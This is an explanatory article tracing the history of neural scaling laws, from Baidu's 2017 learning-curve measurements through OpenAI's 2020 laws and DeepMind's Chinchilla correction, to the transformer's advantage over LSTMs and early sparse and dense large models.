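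The experiments took roughly 50 years of GPU time, and the longest run lasted six weeks. For language, the team used the Billion Word Benchmark with a vocabulary of the 10,000 most common words. The largest speech dataset had 11,940 hours of recordings. The team trained the image classifiers on one to 800 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 contest categories.

### How steep the curves were

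The table gives the exponents and what they imply. The last row shows the slower of the two most common theoretical predictions.

| Task | Quantity measured | Exponent | Reduction from ten times the data | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | Loss | −0.066 | 14% | 39,000 times |
| Predicting characters | Loss | −0.094 | 19% | 1,600 times |
| Translation | Wrong tokens | −0.128 | 26% | 225 times |
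| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| Image classification | Wrong first guesses | −0.309 | 51% | 9 times |
| Theory | Error | −0.5 | 68% | 4 times |

For the word models, the more precise exponent is −0.0656. Ten times the data multiplies the loss by 10^−0.0656, or about 0.86, a 14% reduction. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.0656) times the data, or about 39,000 times. A model trained on a billion words would need 39 trillion words, roughly the size of Qwen3's training set, to halve its loss.

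A 14% reduction is more useful than it sounds, because the loss is a logarithm. A model with a loss of 4.0 does as well, on average, as one that gives the right word a one in 55 chance. Reducing the loss by 14%, to 3.44, raises that chance to one in 31.

The rows of the table are also not strictly comparable, because the exponent depends on the quantity measured. The same image networks had an exponent of −0.309 for wrong first guesses, −0.350 for loss and −0.488 for top-5 error. A language model's loss also has a floor above zero, because nobody can always predict the next word. If the floor were 2.0, a fall from 4.0 to 3.44 would eliminate 28% of the removable loss. Language models may therefore have been learning faster than the small exponent suggests.

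Hestness and colleagues divide the full learning curve into three regions. In the first, the network has very little data and does no better than guessing. Their image classifiers were in this region until they had about 25 photographs per category. In the second, the power-law region, each further example helps and the curve is straight on logarithmic axes. In the third, the curve flattens near a minimum error set by wrong labels and questions that have no certain answer. None of the networks reached this last region on a real task, so the team could confirm it only on toy problems.

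### Why the language curve might be so flat

No existing theory explained exponents as small as these, and Baidu's researchers invited theorists to try in their 2017 paper. Amodei has since offered a guess, which he calls pure speculation. He suggests that language has a few very common patterns and many rarer ones, from the most frequent words up to the structure of paragraphs. On this account, a small network learns only the common patterns, and a larger one learns more of the rarer ones.

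A simple calculation shows how a long tail could produce a flat curve. It assumes a learner that memorises each fact the first time it sees it and makes a mistake on every fact it has not yet seen. If the frequency of the *i*th most common fact is proportional to 1/*i*², then after *m* examples the learner has seen roughly the first √*m* facts. The remaining facts have a combined frequency proportional to 1/√*m*, so the learner's error has an exponent of −0.5. If frequency falls more slowly, as 1/*i*^1.07, rare facts make up much more of the total, and the same reasoning gives an exponent of −0.065, almost exactly that of the word models. Real networks do much more than memorise facts, so the match may be a coincidence. But the calculation shows that the exponent can depend on the data instead of the learner, as Hestness and colleagues suspected.

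### Better designs moved the line without tilting it

Most surprisingly, a better network design lowered the error at every amount of data but left the slope almost unchanged. For predicting words, the team compared two kinds of recurrent network, which read text one step at a time: the LSTM, then the usual choice for language, and the newer recurrent highway network. Their curves were nearly parallel, with exponents of −0.066 and −0.070. Four-layer LSTMs did about 1.5% worse than two-layer ones but gained just as much from extra data. Two quite different speech recognisers had exponents of −0.299 and −0.296. Switching the character models to the Adam training procedure lowered their loss by about 5% but barely changed the slope.

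If this is true in general, researchers can compare designs on small datasets, with little computation, and scale up only the best one. A blog post of March 2018 with the same title as the paper, *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically* (2018), compares this to a start-up that makes sure customers want its product before it expands. The advice conflicts with the warning from Bell Labs that learning curves can cross. If the lines are parallel, the leader on a small dataset stays ahead, but lines with different slopes eventually cross. The 2017 paper tested only recurrent networks on language, so its results could not rule out a steeper curve for some other design.

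The team also tuned some models more than others. When the word models' loss was above the line at 10% of the dataset, the researchers took this as a sign of poor settings and searched for better ones, which closed most of the gap. This was sensible, and no amount of tuning could have given a model a loss it was incapable of reaching. But they had less reason to keep searching once a model was on the line, so some of the smaller models might have done better with equal effort, which would make the true curve slightly flatter.

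The best network size also grew predictably, but more slowly than the dataset. For two-layer LSTMs, the best number of parameters grew as the dataset size to the power of 0.69, so ten times as much text needed about 4.9 times as many parameters. By the usual formula for training compute, one pass through the larger dataset would take about 49 times as much arithmetic to reduce the loss by 14%.

### Gaps in the evidence

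Baidu's largest training set for the word models was 40% of the Billion Word Benchmark, or about 320 million words. GPT-3 trained on nearly a thousand times as many tokens. A straight line that fits a 400-fold range of data is encouraging but doesn't guarantee the trend will continue for another factor of a thousand. The word models also trained only on the benchmark's shuffled sentences.

Some of these limits came from hardware. Hestness and colleagues most often had to stop because the largest networks no longer fitted in a GPU's memory. They could have divided a network among several chips, but this would have required major changes to their software.

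The Baidu researchers wrote that learning curves could help people estimate the compute needed to reach a given accuracy. They gave no formula for dividing a fixed compute budget between a larger network and more data, a question OpenAI took up in 2020. They also did not test what a lower loss would allow a language model to do, such as write a story, answer a question or attempt a task it had not been trained for. A reader in 2017 could have used the paper to predict the loss of a much larger language model, but would have had no evidence that the model would be useful.

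### Who deserves the credit

The question of who discovered scaling laws first came up again in late 2024, after Amodei described his time at Baidu on Fridman's podcast. Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China’s Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?*, a repost of what appears to be a *South China Morning Post* article, reports that people in AI circles were debating whether Baidu had laid the theoretical foundations for large models before OpenAI. Ng, who had led the Baidu team, called its result a precursor to OpenAI's scaling laws. TWIML AI's biography of the paper's first author, *Joel Hestness*, goes further and calls the work the first to demonstrate predictable scaling laws for modern deep learning.

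Baidu published power laws for neural language models more than two years before OpenAI did. Cortes and colleagues had already shown in 1993 that a neural network's error follows a power law, and that people can use one to decide whether a long training run is worthwhile. Baidu showed that the pattern held across several fields and designs, on much larger datasets, and that the exponents for language were far smaller than any theory predicted. The paper's main point was that existing theory could not explain its measurements, so "theoretical foundations" is the wrong description.

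Some of Baidu's knowledge reached OpenAI through people. Diamos says Amodei understood the implications particularly well and applied the idea to GPT-2. But Big Technology reports that Amodei left Baidu for Google, stayed there ten months and joined OpenAI in 2016. He therefore left Baidu before the systematic measurements appeared and could have taken only the earlier observations about speech with him, though he could have read the paper later. Heewoo Jun, one of the paper's nine authors, later worked at OpenAI and co-wrote its late 2020 study of scaling in images, video and other kinds of data.

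Amodei's own accounts make the path from Baidu to GPT-2 look less direct. He told Fridman that he became convinced some time between 2014 and 2017, and that results from the first GPT made him realise language was the right area to scale up. When an interviewer in a16z's *Improving AI* asked what had given him so much confidence in scaling, he named GPT-2, from 2019. Amodei also says Ilya Sutskever held similar views and may have reached them first. Sutskever had drawn his own conclusions from AlexNet in 2012, so OpenAI would have had at least one senior person who believed in scaling even if nobody had come from Baidu.

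### Why Baidu did not build on the result

Diamos says his group understood what the result implied, but neither he nor Ng explains why Baidu did not go on to train a very large language model. Big Technology reports that people inside Baidu fought over control of the lab's technology and resources, that interference from powerful figures in China drove researchers away, and that the lab fell apart. Ng declined to comment. This turmoil may have cost Baidu people who would have pursued the idea, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The article places it around the time of OpenAI's founding in 2015, two years before the paper, and the lab evidently survived in some form, since O'Reilly's *Joel Hestness* (2018) lists Hestness as a Baidu researcher presenting the results at a conference in September 2018.

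The lab's plans for its language models probably mattered more. The 2017 paper introduces them as components of speech recognition and translation systems, and Diamos recalls that their main job at the time was to act as a spell checker for the speech recogniser. O'Reilly's summary of the 2018 talk likewise presents larger datasets and more compute as ways to improve speech and language products. For those products, the exponents gave little reason to spend heavily on text. Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need significantly more data to become significantly more accurate. Ten times as many recordings would halve the errors of a speech recogniser that Baidu's customers already used, while ten times as much text would reduce a language model's loss by 14%.

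## What did OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws add, and did they depend on the transformer?

Baidu's measurements did not show how best to use a fixed amount of computing, such as a thousand chips for a month. In January 2020, Kaplan and nine colleagues at OpenAI took up that problem. They measured how a language model's loss depends on its size, its training text and its training compute, and derived a rule for dividing a budget between a larger model and more text. The rule was wrong, though laboratories followed something like it for two years. Nearly all the measurements came from one kind of network, the transformer, so it is unclear whether an older design would have given anyone the same reason to build a very large model.

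### Three power laws

OpenAI's models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The text came from WebText2, which added ten months of Reddit links to GPT-2's training set. To measure the effect of model size, data or compute separately, the team made sure that the other two did not limit the model's performance. For size, they trained each network on all the text until it had almost stopped improving. For data, they trained a network of about 700 million parameters on samples of different sizes, and ended each run when the loss on held-out text stopped falling. For compute, they looked for the network size that gave the lowest loss at each budget.

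| Quantity increased | Exponent | Reduction in loss from ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | 9,000 times |
| Training text | 0.095 | 20% | 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 11% | 1 million times |

Compute has the smallest exponent because any increase must be split between a larger model and more data. The laws for size and compute hold over ranges of a million-fold or more. The law for data covers a range of only a few hundred-fold, about the same as Baidu's. The data exponent is larger than the 0.066 that Baidu found for word models, but the two teams used different texts and vocabularies, so this does not show that OpenAI's models learned faster.

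The shape of the network hardly affected its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's design, which has 48 narrower ones. As loss on WebText2 fell, loss on books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl also fell, remaining higher by a roughly constant amount. Someone who wanted a better model could therefore concentrate on its size more than on the details of its design.

Like Baidu's team, Kaplan and colleagues did not know whether a lower loss would lead to better performance on useful tasks. They wrote that researchers still had to find this out, and suggested that smooth progress in the loss might hide sudden changes in ability.

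### A rule for spending compute

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a laboratory with a fixed budget can double the size of its model only by halving the text. A very small model reads a great deal but cannot learn much from it. A very large one runs out of budget before it has read enough. The best size lies somewhere between, and Kaplan and colleagues estimated how it grows with the compute *C*:

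best number of parameters ∝ *C*^0.73

best number of tokens ∝ *C*^0.27

The exponents add up to 1 because parameters multiplied by tokens must grow as fast as compute. Under the rule, a model trained with a thousand times the compute should be about 155 times larger and trained on only 6.5 times as much text.

They favoured size because large models learned more from each token. To reach the same loss, the largest model needed almost 100 times less text than the smallest. Training a model until it stopped improving also wasted compute. By their formulas, the most compute-efficient way to reach a given loss is to train a larger model and stop while its loss is still about 10% above its eventual minimum. Compared with training a smaller model to within 2% of its minimum, this takes 2.7 times as many parameters but 65% less compute.

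The rule also suited large clusters. Most of the extra text could go into bigger batches, so the number of parameter updates, which must happen one after another, barely increased. A laboratory with enough well-connected chips could therefore use much more compute without training for much longer.

*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues) appeared in September 2019, four months before OpenAI's paper. According to Kaplan and colleagues, it fits a similar formula for how error depends on model size and dataset size together, and makes similar predictions. Academics wrote it with some funding from the US National Science Foundation. Kaplan's team also saw parallels between their advice on compute and Aran Komatsuzaki's 2019 paper, *One epoch is all you need*. The general form of the law would have been public without OpenAI,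 whose own contribution was to measure transformers over a much wider range and turn the result into a plan for spending money.

Kaplan and colleagues recognized that their rule for allocating compute would eventually conflict with their separate formula for how much text a model needs to avoid overfitting. As compute increased, the amount of text needed to avoid overfitting grew with an exponent roughly twice that of the amount in the compute rule. They estimated that the two would conflict at about 10,000 petaflop-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, though they thought this could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. That point seemed remote at the scale of their experiments, but GPT-3, which OpenAI described four months later, used more than a third of that compute.

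### How much more text does a larger model need?

In 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, revisited how to divide compute between model size and training text. They concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the two should grow at the same rate. The paper is usually called Chinchilla, after the model they built to test the idea.

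The published rules look wildly inconsistent for a model eight times larger than the last one.

| Source | What the researchers asked | Increase in text |
|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, 2017 | Which size of network fits a given dataset best? | 20 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | How much text keeps overfitting negligible? | 5 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | Which split of a fixed budget gives the lowest loss? | 2 times |
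| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | Which split of a fixed budget gives the lowest loss? | 8 times |

Only the last two rows concern the same question. Baidu fixed the dataset and ignored compute in its experiments. The best model size grew as the dataset to the power of 0.69, so a model eight times larger called for 8^(1/0.69), or about 20, times as much data. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their own trend was the opposite, with text growing more slowly than the model. But they used dropout and stopped each run before overfitting set in, so they expected a larger model always to do better and a dataset had no single best model size. They could only ask how much text would keep the penalty for overfitting small. Baidu had trained its word models without dropout, which makes an oversized network more likely to overfit.

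Baidu did not measure the best use of compute in 2017, so OpenAI did not lose a correct answer that Baidu had already found.

### The Chinchilla correction

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and recorded which had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
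- They chose nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and found the size at the bottom of the resulting valley.
- They fitted one formula to all the runs.

The best size grew as compute to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively. Kaplan's exponent was 0.73.

The third method is the easiest to follow with numbers. It treats the loss as a sum of three parts, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens:

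loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

The first part of the formula is the lowest loss any model can reach. The second is the loss added when the model is too small, and the third is the loss added when it gets too little training. The table applies the formula to different ways of dividing GPT-3's training compute between model size and amount of training.

| Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for text | Loss |
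|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 0.3 trillion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 50 billion | 1.0 trillion | 0.09 | 0.18 | 1.96 |
| 25 billion | 2.1 trillion | 0.12 | 0.15 | 1.95 |
| 5 billion | 10.5 trillion | 0.20 | 0.09 | 1.99 |

GPT-3 had too little training text for its size, and this shortage caused four fifths of its avoidable loss. The small differences in the last column matter because even a small reduction in loss takes a great deal of compute. According to the formula, a model with a good balance of size and training text could have matched GPT-3's loss with about a third of its compute.

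At the best split, an extra dollar helps equally whether it goes to a larger model or more text. A 1% increase in parameters cuts the size penalty by 0.34%, and a 1% increase in tokens cuts the text penalty by 0.28%. The split is therefore best when 0.34 × the size penalty equals 0.28 × the text penalty, which is almost exactly true in the third row. If the two exponents were the same, the best ratio of tokens to parameters would never change. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that, with both exponents at 0.35, the constant for text must be 2.85 times the constant for size to give the well-known ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

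Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their prediction. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The team used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a large range of tests. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, it averaged 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. These results were much stronger evidence than another fitted curve, because the team had made its prediction before training Chinchilla. A smaller model is also cheaper to use after training.

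OpenAI does not seem to have followed its own rule exactly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) converts the rule into ordinary units. Under that version, a model trained with GPT-3's compute should have about 500 billion parameters and be trained on 100 billion tokens. OpenAI made GPT-3 about a third of that size and trained it on three times as much text. The rule probably encouraged OpenAI to build a large model, but something else, perhaps the difficulty of running one, kept it smaller than the rule implied.

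### Why OpenAI got the split wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind blamed the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the parameters. Programmers usually reduce it gradually, so that the last corrections are small and precise. Kaplan's team used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for nearly every model. When they measured a model's loss much earlier in the schedule, its learning rate was still high and its loss was worse than it needed to be. This made short runs, and therefore small amounts of text, look less effective than they were. Hoffmann's team also pointed out that many of OpenAI's models had under 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's had more than 500 million.

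Nobody had tested whether this plausible explanation accounted for the gap. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) did so in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. Using models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, they reproduced OpenAI's result and then removed its suspected errors one at a time. OpenAI's unadjusted exponent was 0.88, and it fell to the published 0.73 only after a correction for batch size. The table shows Porian's results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text.

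| Change made, in order | Exponent for model size | Growth of best model for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's method | 0.84 | 6.8 times |
| Count the arithmetic in the last layer | 0.71 | 5.1 times |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 4.0 times |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 3.7 times |
| Tune batch size and other settings for each model | 0.50 | 3.1 times |

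The learning-rate schedule, which DeepMind suspected (fourth row), made little difference. Porian and colleagues reached 0.50 even with a constant learning rate, so gradually reducing the rate cannot be essential to the result.

The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their parameter count, along with the table that turns tokens into numbers, because counting only the remaining parameters gave cleaner curves. The excluded parts are a small share of a model the size of GPT-2 but nearly all of a tiny one. By Kaplan's count, a network with one layer of width 8 has 768 parameters, the size of the smallest in the study, but its vocabulary table has another 50,257 × 8, or about 400,000. The largest model was two million times the size of such a network by Kaplan's count, but only about 4,000 times its size with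 the table included. Leaving these parts out made small models appear to need far less compute than they did, and made the best model size appear to grow too steeply with compute.

The length of the warm-up was a separate mistake. Training usually begins with very small corrections, which then grow, because large ones can wreck a network whose parameters are still random. OpenAI's warm-up lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.6 billion tokens, for every model, although many of the smaller ones should have finished training by then. Completing the warm-up took extra text, so small compute budgets appeared to require a lot of text and larger budgets only slightly more.

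*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) reached a similar conclusion without training large models. Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's formula to simulate 20 models across OpenAI's range of sizes, then left the vocabulary table out of the parameter count, as OpenAI had. The simulated exponent was close to OpenAI's published 0.73. They therefore attribute the published figure mainly to the way OpenAI counted parameters, while Porian and colleagues attribute the unadjusted figure to several errors together. The two accounts are compatible because OpenAI's correction for batch size had already removed part of the problem.

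*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) tried to repeat the third method in Chinchilla's analysis. According to a later survey, the team could not recover the published formula and found it inconsistent with the description of the experiment. The exact losses in the GPT-3 table above are therefore somewhat doubtful. The advice to increase model size and training text together is safer, because the other two methods and later studies by other groups support it, though one of those studies found that better text lowers the best number of tokens per parameter.

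*(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), shows how easily such mistakes could go unnoticed. Only 19 of the papers came with analysis code, and 15 did not give their method for counting parameters or compute. Only 13 included any model with more than 2 billion parameters, although people use scaling laws mainly to predict the performance of much larger ones. Li and colleagues also criticise Porian's team for fitting each law to interpolated losses from only 16 training runs, one per model size, although the project included more than 900 runs.

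Researchers are still revising the formula. Chinchilla's version adds separate penalties for limited model size and limited training text, whereas OpenAI's let the two interact. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with OpenAI's interaction. On one large set of training runs, its formula predicted the loss of models larger than those used for the fit with about a third of the error of Chinchilla's.

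The finding that larger models reliably had a lower loss still held. The mistake was in how to divide compute between model size and training data, and it wasted a moderate amount. Kaplan's team had estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size would need only 20% more compute to reach the same loss. OpenAI could build GPT-3 with a flawed rule because nearly any sensible way of using that much more compute would have produced a better model than GPT-2.

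### How transformers kept the chips busy

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Until then, the usual language model was the LSTM, which keeps its memory of the text so far in a fixed-size list of numbers. An LSTM must update this list after each token before it can process the next, so a passage of 1,024 tokens takes 1,024 steps in sequence.

Graphics processors are bad at this kind of work because they need many independent calculations at once. If a program trains on 512 passages at once, each with 1,024 positions, an LSTM layer can multiply its weights by only 512 columns of numbers at each step, one for each passage, and must finish that step before starting the next. A transformer layer processes every position in every passage together, which gives the chip 512 × 1,024, or 524,288, columns to work on. The transformer's layers still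 have to run in order, but GPT-2 has only 48 of them. Larger batches would keep the chip busier with an LSTM too, but neither larger batches nor more chips would shorten the chain of 1,024 steps.

The transformer avoids the chain with a calculation called attention. For each position, the network computes how relevant every earlier position is and takes a weighted average of the information stored there. In "The dog that chased the cats was tired", the position before "was" can draw directly on "dog", four words back, and the network can learn that the verb should be singular. During training the whole passage is already known, so the computer can do this for all positions at once. It only has to hide the later tokens from each position, because otherwise the model could copy the next token instead of predicting it.

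Attention requires much more computation as passages get longer. The network must compare about 525,000 pairs of positions in a passage of 1,024 tokens, and four times as many in a passage twice as long. The transformer's speed advantage over the LSTM also applies mainly to training, because when generating text, both must produce one token before starting the next.

Google published the design, so OpenAI could use it without having to invent it, and so could everybody else.

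### Where LSTMs fell behind

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs on the same text as their transformers and compared models with equal numbers of parameters. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of a passage just as well but fell behind later. Their predictions stopped improving after about 100 tokens of context, while the transformers' predictions kept improving through all 1,024. An LSTM has to compress all the earlier text into a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer can access each earlier token in its context directly.

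The comparison may be a little unfair to the LSTM. The paper credits one person with the LSTM experiments and four with the optimised transformer software, so the transformers may have received more care. But it compares the designs by size, which leaves out the transformer's further advantage in training time.

Baidu's language experiments were poorly suited to detecting the weakness that OpenAI later measured, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Hestness and colleagues had found that a better design lowers the loss without changing the slope, but the language models they compared were all recurrent and had trained on shuffled sentences. In that dataset, words more than a few dozen back could hardly have helped to predict the next one, so a model that made good use of 1,000 tokens would have had little advantage.

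### Did the slope depend on the design?

Gundlach and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested this directly. They trained LSTMs, modern transformers and "retro" transformers that lacked several improvements made since 2017. They then subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from each loss and fitted a power law in compute to the remainder.

| Design | Exponent |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
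| Retro transformer | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

The two transformers have nearly parallel lines, as Baidu would have predicted. The LSTM's line is clearly flatter, so its disadvantage grows with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. With these exponents, the transformer's advantage roughly doubles for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

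This weakens Baidu's advice to compare designs on small datasets and enlarge the winner. A researcher with a small budget would have seen that the transformer was better, but might have badly underestimated its advantage at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the progress in training methods that they could measure up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale. Most of the other improvements they tested saved less than half of the compute, whatever the size of the model.

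If the fitted lines continued far enough, they would be almost enough to settle whether the scaling laws depended on the transformer. Extended to the 10²¹ FLOP of GPT-2, they imply that an LSTM would have needed around 1,300 times as much compute to reach the same loss, or about four times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The factor would be about 250 if the gap between the exponents were a quarter smaller, and about 10,000 if it were a quarter larger.

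These numbers are rough, because the largest transformer in the study had 29 million parameters and the calculation extends the lines several thousand-fold. The passages were only 128 tokens long, which probably hid part of the transformer's advantage. But the training procedure adjusted each LSTM using only 32 tokens at a time, which may have held it back, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more thorough tuning could have given it a steeper line. They also cite other estimates that the advantage was 20 to 60 times at the budgets of the late 2010s. Even a factor of 20 would have mattered a great deal, since Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, and 20 times that is $240 million, more than OpenAI had raised as a non-profit.

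### A recurrent network that scales

A newer recurrent design complicates the case for the transformer. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues compared xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, with transformers modelled on Meta's Llama 2. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, the largest with nearly 100 times the compute of GPT-2. The xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer at every amount of training compute they tested.

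xLSTM's advantage came from requiring less computation. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the passage length, while that needed for xLSTM's memory grows only in proportion to the length. Beck and colleagues could therefore train a larger xLSTM than transformer with the same amount of computation. With prompts of 16,000 tokens, xLSTM also took 30 to 50% less time to produce its first token than a transformer of the same size.

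Several of the researchers work for NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM, and one of them, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the original LSTM. They had a strong incentive to make their own design look good, though they trained xLSTM and the transformer on the same text with the same recipe. They compared only loss and speed, not whether the models could answer questions or follow instructions, and their transformer was an ordinary design from 2023.

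More importantly, the xLSTM in this study does not read step by step during training. In the old LSTM, the previous output helps to decide what the network keeps and what it forgets, so each step has to wait for the last. The new version makes those decisions from the current input alone. If *x* is what each token adds to the memory and *f* is the fraction of the old memory that survives, the memory after three tokens is:

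*x*₃ + *f*₃*x*₂ + *f*₃*f*₂*x*₁

A computer can calculate every *x* and *f* within a layer at the same time and combine them afterwards. Like the transformer, this gives a graphics processor the large matrix multiplications it needs.

A large language model does not have to be a transformer. At the computing prices of 2019 and 2020, it needed a network that could process a whole passage in parallel during training and still use words from far back. In principle a recurrent network could have met both conditions, but the transformer was the design available in 2017. The recurrent network xLSTM was published in 2024, after seven years of work on transformers, and its designers borrowed a good deal from them, including the alternation of layers that mix information between positions with layers that process each position separately.

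## Who else was building large language models before and after GPT-3?

By May 2020, when OpenAI described GPT-3, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Facebook had all trained transformers with more than two billion parameters on text. Google had also built very large language models before it published the transformer in 2017.

| Published | Organisation | Model | Parameters (billions) | Training compute (FLOP) |
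|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Google | Language model (LSTM) | 1.04 | 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| September 2016 | Google | Translation system | 0.28 | – |
| January 2017 | Google | Sparse language model | 137 | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| June 2018 | OpenAI | GPT-1 | 0.12 | – |
| October 2018 | Google | BERT | 0.34 | – |
| February 2019 | OpenAI | GPT-2 | 1.5 | 10²¹ |
| September 2019 | Nvidia | Megatron | 8.3 | 8 × 10²¹ |
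| October 2019 | Google | T5 | 11 | 4 × 10²² |
| January 2020 | Google | Meena | 2.6 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| February 2020 | Microsoft | Turing-NLG | 17 | – |
| April 2020 | Facebook | Blender | 9.4 | – |
| May 2020 | OpenAI | GPT-3 | 175 | 3.1 × 10²³ |

Patterson and colleagues give the compute for T5, Meena and GPT-3. The other figures are estimates from chip speeds or operation counts, and could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

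GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as Turing-NLG, the largest dense model before it. Its lead in compute was much smaller, since Google had used about a third as much to train Meena, which it announced four months before GPT-3.

### Why sparse and dense parameter counts cannot be compared

Google's 2017 model had 137 billion parameters, nearly as many as GPT-3, but it has the smallest known training compute in the table. The model was sparse and used fewer than one in 10,000 of its parameters on each token, whereas an ordinary, dense network uses all of them.

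Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, explain how it worked. Between two LSTM layers they placed 131,072 small networks, called experts, with about a million parameters each. For every word, a gating network scored the experts, and the program kept only the four it had chosen. It then added up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight *g*:

output = *g*₁ × expert₁ + *g*₂ × expert₂ + *g*₃ × expert₃ + …

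*g* is zero for all but four experts, so the computer can skip the rest. The model, including its LSTM layers, performed about 10 million multiplications per word. GPT-2 performed about 150 times as many, although it has about a ninetieth of the parameters.

Google later built larger sparse models with the transformer. GShard translated between languages, and the Switch Transformer simplified the choice of experts.

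| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's sparse model, 2017 | 137 billion | About 10 million | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| GShard, 2020 | 619 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Switch Transformer, 2021 | 1,500 billion | 1.5 billion | 8.2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |

When Shazeer and colleagues increased the number of experts from 4 to 4,096 with almost no change in the arithmetic per word, perplexity on the Billion Word Benchmark fell by 24%. More arithmetic also helped. Across three of their models with about 4.3 billion parameters each, perplexity fell from 34.1 to 31.3 to 28.0 as the multiplications per word rose from 9 million to 34 million to 143 million. Comparing models by total parameters therefore makes sparse models look more capable than they are, while comparing them by compute makes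 them look less capable, since a sparse model performs better than a dense one that uses the same amount of arithmetic.

Adding experts also stopped helping beyond a certain point. The team trained on batches of about 2.5 million words, so with 131,072 experts, each received an average of 76 words per batch. That model, with 137 billion parameters, had a slightly higher perplexity than one with half as many experts. Both were trained on shuffled news sentences, which had the same drawback as the Billion Word Benchmark.

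The 2017 paper nevertheless states the ambitious goal of training a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words, which the team thought would only take more hardware. At 10 million multiplications per word, training such a model would have needed about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 5,000 times less than GPT-3. Some people at Google were therefore thinking about enormous language models three years before GPT-3, but they hoped to avoid most of the computation.

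### Products, software and bets on scale

Google built its early language models to improve its products or their components. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues pursued better language models partly because these often improve speech recognition, translation and summarisation. Their best single model took three weeks to train on 32 graphics processors and reduced the best perplexity on the Billion Word Benchmark from 51.3 to 30.0. Under the heading "Size Matters", they reported that their best models were the largest that fitted in a processor's memory. They hoped that large shared datasets would do for language what ImageNet had done for vision.

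Google used the translation system in a live product. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports about 60% fewer errors than the previous system made on several popular language pairs. A company could justify paying for that much improvement without any theory about where larger models might lead.

GPT-1 and BERT were general-purpose models that others could adapt to their own tasks. BERT learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides of the gap, which is useful for understanding a passage but poorly suited to writing one. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a "gold rush" towards larger models after BERT's success. Google's T5 extended the approach by treating every language task as turning one text into another, so one pretrained model could handle them all.

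Nvidia trained a large model, Megatron, to demonstrate a method for training such models on many chips. In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) wrote that they wanted to provide tools for the trend towards larger models. They showed how to split a transformer's matrices among chips with a few additions to ordinary software. One V100 chip ran a smaller model at 39 teraflops, and 512 of them ran Megatron at 15,100, about 76% of perfect scaling. At that speed, the 512 chips could have done GPT-3's arithmetic in eight months. Nvidia sells the chips, so it gained from the trend whoever trained the models. Microsoft likewise announced Turing-NLG together with DeepSpeed, its own software for training large models.

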